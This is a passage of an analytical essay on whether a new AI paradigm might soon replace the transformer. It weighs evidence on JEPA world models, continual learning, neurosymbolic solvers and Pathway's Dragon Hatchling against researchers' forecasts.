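The effect on a forecast depends on how much of the speed-up carries over to the search for new paradigms. Counting from 1950 at a fixed rate gave a 25% chance of another large landmark within five years. If the whole of METR's twofold estimate applied from now on, the chance would be 42%. The low and high ends of METR's range would give 31% and 55%. If coding and testing took half of the time needed to establish a new paradigm, and AI made them ten times as fast but sped up nothing else, the chance would be about 40%. A forecaster who thinks nearly all of the wait is for somebody to have the right idea, and that AI can't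 yet supply it, should stay close to 25%.

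## Could the next scalable method already exist?

The next scalable method may already be in print, perhaps in a paper with disappointing results, so people and AI agents looking for it may not have to invent it. Researchers don't recognise that a method scales until somebody has scaled it, which also means that counts of recent scalable methods are probably too low.

### How long earlier methods waited

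The time between publication and proof at scale was 26 years for backpropagation, 23 for convolutional networks, five for diffusion and three for the transformer. The average is about 14 years, but these are closer to three cases than four, because AlexNet proved both backpropagation and convolutional networks at scale.

The wait between a method's publication and its success seems to have become much shorter. More money, faster hardware and quicker publication probably explain part of this. The rest may be an illusion, because the only recent methods on the list are those that succeeded quickly. A method published in 2015 that needs 25 years won't be on it until 2040.

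A rough correction is possible. Suppose that ideas for scalable methods appear at a steady rate and that each then waits w years. Of the ideas published in the last T years, the share that have proved themselves by now is

share recognised = 1 − w/T

or zero if w is longer than T. Over ten years, the share is 70% for a three-year wait, 50% for a five-year wait and zero for the two long ones. If all four waits are equally likely, the average is 30%, so one recognised method implies about three in total. Over fifty years the average is 72%, so two recognised methods also imply about three. Those answers fit together only if nearly all the methods of the last fifty years came in the last ten, which shows how little four waits can support.

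The correction applies only when methods are dated by when the idea first appeared. A forecaster who dates them by when they were proven, and wants to know when the next proof will come, can ignore it.

### Did the methods wait for data?

Edge's 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggests that the long waits were for data. It compares the age of the main algorithm with that of the main dataset in each of six famous successes.

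| Success | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet at recognising objects, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
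| Average | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

According to the essay, breakthroughs follow datasets about six times as quickly as they follow algorithms, and building better datasets might speed up progress tenfold.

The averages are right, but the sample is too small and too selective for that conclusion. It includes only six cases, all successes, so it leaves out any good dataset that didn't lead to one. The algorithms all date from 1983 to 1992, so later successes were bound to show longer gaps between algorithm and success.

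The essay also dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. It dates each algorithm by an early ancestor of the variant the winning program used, but often dates the data by their latest version. Part of Watson's text came from Wikipedia, which was ten years old in 2011, but the essay counts from a 2010 update. If it had dated GoogLeNet by its own design, the algorithm's age would have been zero instead of 25 years. Teams also collect data for projects they have already planned, and such data will be new whether or not a lack of data had delayed the project.

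The essay guessed that the algorithms and hardware for writing long texts might already exist, and that only the right data was missing. Web text did turn out to be the right data, but the transformer appeared a year after the essay, and LSTMs would have needed far more compute to learn as much from the same text.

### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions. Yann LeCun's version, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of the scene. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, whereas a video generator has to predict every pixel.

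Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a study that LeCun co-wrote, trained one network to describe a video with parts hidden and another to predict the description of the hidden parts. Training minimises

error = |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|

Here x is the video with gaps and y is the full video. E is the network that describes, P is the network that predicts, and Ē is a slowly updated copy of E. The slow copy is meant to stop the networks from reducing the error to zero by describing every video in the same way.

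The describing network, or encoder, had up to 1 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of video. The team then trained a smaller predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting system could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. Scale helped only modestly with recognising actions and objects. Eleven times as many videos added 1 percentage point to average accuracy, and a model more than three times as large added another 1.5.

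Stronger evidence of scaling came in October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. To act, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The model imagines the results of many sequences of actions, and a search program chooses the one that ends closest to the picture. The error in these imagined sequences followed the formula

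L = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is compute, E here is the minimum error, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The exponent changes with compute, rather than staying fixed as in an ordinary scaling law, so the line bends on a logarithmic graph. The formula still predicted the error of models larger than those used to fit it.

Lower error also led to better actions. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could solve tasks that involved handling objects. On a real robot arm, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

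This is the best scaling result for any of the candidates, but it depended on the encoder, which the team kept fixed. Scaling was predictable with a new version of the encoder but not with the previous one, so someone who had tried only the older version could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't scale. The predictor is still a transformer, so LeCun's approach changes what the network learns to predict, much as diffusion does, but not the architecture.

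Smaller studies are less encouraging. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that a JEPA model's error in predicting one step ahead is a poor guide to how well it plans. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), planning success fell sharply after mild changes to things like colour, shape and background. These findings are compatible with the scaling law, because Zholus's team measured error over whole imagined sequences and compared models of different sizes. But it is unclear how much lower error helps in unfamiliar places.

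Data may be the biggest limit. The robot recordings that included actions totaled 6,692 hours, about nine months of continuous activity. Transformer reports that companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The head of one world-model company told the publication that today's general-purpose models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

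### Learning from experience alone

David Silver wants AI to learn as AlphaZero did, by trial and error and without human data. He and Rich Sutton set out this vision in a 2025 paper, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. They want agents that keep adapting for months or years and use world models to predict the consequences of their actions.

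Investors valued Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, at $5 billion in April 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several new recruits worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which could beat top players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. The company has no product yet, so AlphaZero and AlphaStar are still the best evidence for the approach. AlphaStar is weak evidence for learning from experience alone, because it began by imitating recordings of human games.

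The main difficulty is that agents can succeed too rarely to learn much, as Karpathy found with web agents at OpenAI. Pre-training on human text avoids this problem, and Silver hasn't yet shown what could replace pre-training outside games.

### Continual learning

Developers normally train a language model and then freeze its parameters. A model that learned continually would keep changing them during use. Two problems make this difficult. Learning something new can overwrite what the network knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network that has trained for a long time can also lose some of its ability to learn.

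Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in "Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning" (2023). They gave a network a long series of tasks, and in each one it had to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units so that the network always has some fresh ones.

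Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises an interview in which Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That is a bold extrapolation, because the algorithm was designed to fix a different problem, loss of plasticity, and was tested on networks that were tiny by current standards. Sutton and Javed think a cure is worth trying for because the world is far more complicated than any model of it, so a model that stops learning will always go out of date.

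The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, also considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces. Continual learning would be hard to place in the counts. It belongs in the fine count if developers can add it to a language model as one more stage of training, but it could enter the coarse count if it requires a different kind of network.

### Rules and networks together

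A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, programs or concepts that a computer can search and check. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a net that still has holes however tightly you weave it. Cao wants to add a map of concepts that the system can revise as it works.

The company's early example was a design for a strong, light and flexible sheet, modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design, so the example doesn't show that the extra machinery was necessary.

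François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests give a clearer measure. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the second test, ARC-AGI-2, for $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best neural solver, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

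Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in December scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal attributes the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and systems that adapt during the test, so we can't attribute all of it to symbolic reasoning.

Neither result shows how well the method would work with a thousand times the compute. Case and Danger's solver relies partly on built-in patterns for objects and shapes, and Sutton's history of AI gives good reason to expect that such knowledge will help at first but that the gains will then level off. Case and Danger call their work a proof of concept and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

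### Pathway's Dragon Hatchling

Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, is developing a replacement for the transformer called the Dragon Hatchling. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe it as a network of artificial neurons that keeps its short-term memory in the connections between them. When activity in neuron i leads to activity in neuron j, the connection σ between them grows stronger:

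increase in σᵢⱼ = Yᵢ × Xⱼ

Y and X are the activities of the two connected neurons. These connections change as the model reads, while its trained parameters stay fixed. An LSTM with n neurons remembers about n numbers, but a network with a changeable connection between every pair of neurons can remember about n².

The design matched GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation, at 10 million to 1 billion parameters and with the same training data. Matching a 2019 design doesn't pass the third test, which requires a lead at equal compute.

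*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, August 2026) presented a version that reasons without writing out its steps. It reads the examples it is given into memory, updates its internal state many times and then produces only the answer. With 150 million parameters, it solved 29.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of Chollet's tests, at $0.0007 a puzzle. The leading language models score 97% to 98%, at $0.50 to $0.60 a puzzle, according to TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*.

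The model had learned part of a general rule for sorting, but couldn't reliably extend it. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it could sort up to five bars by length almost perfectly, but it solved only 1 of 24 puzzles with eight bars. When Engdahl's team added an eight-bar example to a similar set of examples, the number solved rose from 0 to 13 of 24.

A month later, an ordinary transformer did much better on the same puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the model, which has 75 million parameters, half as many as Pathway's. Training it from scratch and answering all the puzzles took a little over four hours on one GPU. At $3 an hour, that is about 3 cents a puzzle, which is more than Pathway's figure, but Pathway's excludes training. Specialising in the puzzles may therefore explain more of Pathway's result than the new architecture does.

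Engdahl and colleagues also write that early experiments confirm transformer-like scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters. If so, the design would easily pass the first test. But they give no measurements, and much of the model's design is a trade secret.

### How the candidates do on the three tests

| Candidate | Largest scale tested | Predictable over 1,000× compute | Several kinds of task | Lead at equal compute |
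|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | 8 billion parameters | probably, for robots | partly, video and robots | not shown |
| Experience alone | AlphaZero and AlphaStar | yes, in board games | no | unclear |
| Continual learning | small networks | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Neurosymbolic systems | small puzzle solvers | not shown | partly | not shown |
| Dragon Hatchling | 1 billion parameters, with 600 billion claimed | claimed, without data | yes | no, a tie |

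The "probably" for world models depends on how much more data the larger models were trained on. The largest model is about 360 times the size of the smallest, so if it was also trained on three times as much data, the range of compute would be more than 1,000-fold.

None of the candidates passes all three tests, but neither did the transformer at first. At the end of 2017 it had results in translation and grammar and a lead over LSTMs, but no scaling law. Most designs with similar early results came to nothing, so the table justifies watching these candidates, but not expecting much from any one of them.

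### What Hassabis and Altman are betting on

In a podcast interview, Hassabis gave roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. If they are, somebody may already have published them. In 2005, successful AI systems made little use of large convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, though both ideas had been published more than 15 years earlier.

Altman is betting that a better method exists, one that would bring another gain as large as the transformer's over the LSTM. Whether AGI needs such a method is a separate question. In March 2026 remarks quoted by Marcus, Altman also suggested using AI to look for it. Gundlach's team estimated the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 350-fold with 2023 budgets. Training compute takes about three and a half years to grow that much at its past rate of 5.4-fold a year.

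Altman didn't claim to have found the architecture. Transformer reports that OpenAI has since hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. The hire suggests that OpenAI is serious about the search, but it isn't evidence that the search will succeed.

### Byrnes's case for a much simpler method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much larger gain than Altman does. He thinks language models will never reach AGI, but that a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning method will. His main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex, the folded outer layer, repeats roughly the same small circuit about 100 million times. The instructions for building it fit in the small human genome, and the same brain that evolved for life on the savannah later invented farming, science and rockets.

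Based on this and his views on how the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that the new method will need about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. He also expects it to go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, with perhaps 30 person-years of research or less after its first impressive results.

Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after they first become possible, but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. A short, elegant proof can also be very hard to find, and he points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that has stayed open for a very long time despite a $1 million prize.

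In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after Riemann stated it. The long wait supports Byrnes's point that rewards and clever people don't guarantee a quick discovery. But AI's role in the proof weakens his claim that language models will contribute to the search for a new paradigm only as ordinary research tools.

The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but weaker evidence that the method is simple enough for people to find soon. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune the brain, and a short genome can encode a design that is hard to work out. Byrnes himself notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex does.

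Byrnes's compute estimate is also much lower than the brain's example supports. One rough estimate is that a human brain performs 3 × 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, about the same as GPT-3's training. A thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2022 is about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the brain estimate. Estimates for the brain are uncertain enough that Byrnes could be right, but if this one is correct, the new method would have to be over a hundred times as efficient as the brain.

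A training run of that size would take one H100 about ten weeks and cost roughly $5,000. The cheaper the method, the more people could have stumbled on it, so Byrnes has to argue that nearly all the difficulty is in finding the idea. If he is right, counts of scalable methods would be little help in predicting when it will arrive, because they record methods that succeeded by using more and more compute.

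### Alexander's stored proposals

Scott Alexander expects a much smoother change. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after old ones stopped turning compute into results efficiently. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have. He expects one of these to work and progress to resume at the same rate.

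He also doesn't expect another five-year delay like the one between the transformer and ChatGPT, because developers spent most of that time scaling up and the data centres now exist. A laboratory that found a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

The low cost of experiments supports part of this. A run of 10^22 FLOP, about the amount of compute at which JEPA models began to solve object-handling tasks, costs roughly $21,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A laboratory could try 1,000 proposals at that scale for $21 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI may spend on experiments in a year.

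But one trial each may not be enough. The earlier JEPA encoder would have failed its trial, and so might any other proposal that lacked one necessary part. Neural networks were available throughout the 1990s and 2000s, yet the confusion lasted for decades, not months. Laboratories now have far more money and compute, which would help most with methods that are complete and lack only scale. For those methods, it seems plausible that the confusion would last only a few months.

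Alexander's prediction of an unchanged pace is harder to defend, because it conflicts with his point about the data centres. The transformer's advantage grew as budgets did, which spread its effects over several years. A successor with an equally large advantage could start with today's budgets, so its first big training run might bring several years of progress at once. Byrnes expects a sudden jump for a similar reason. Progress would stay on trend only if the new method began with a small advantage, or if developers needed several years to make it work well on large machines.
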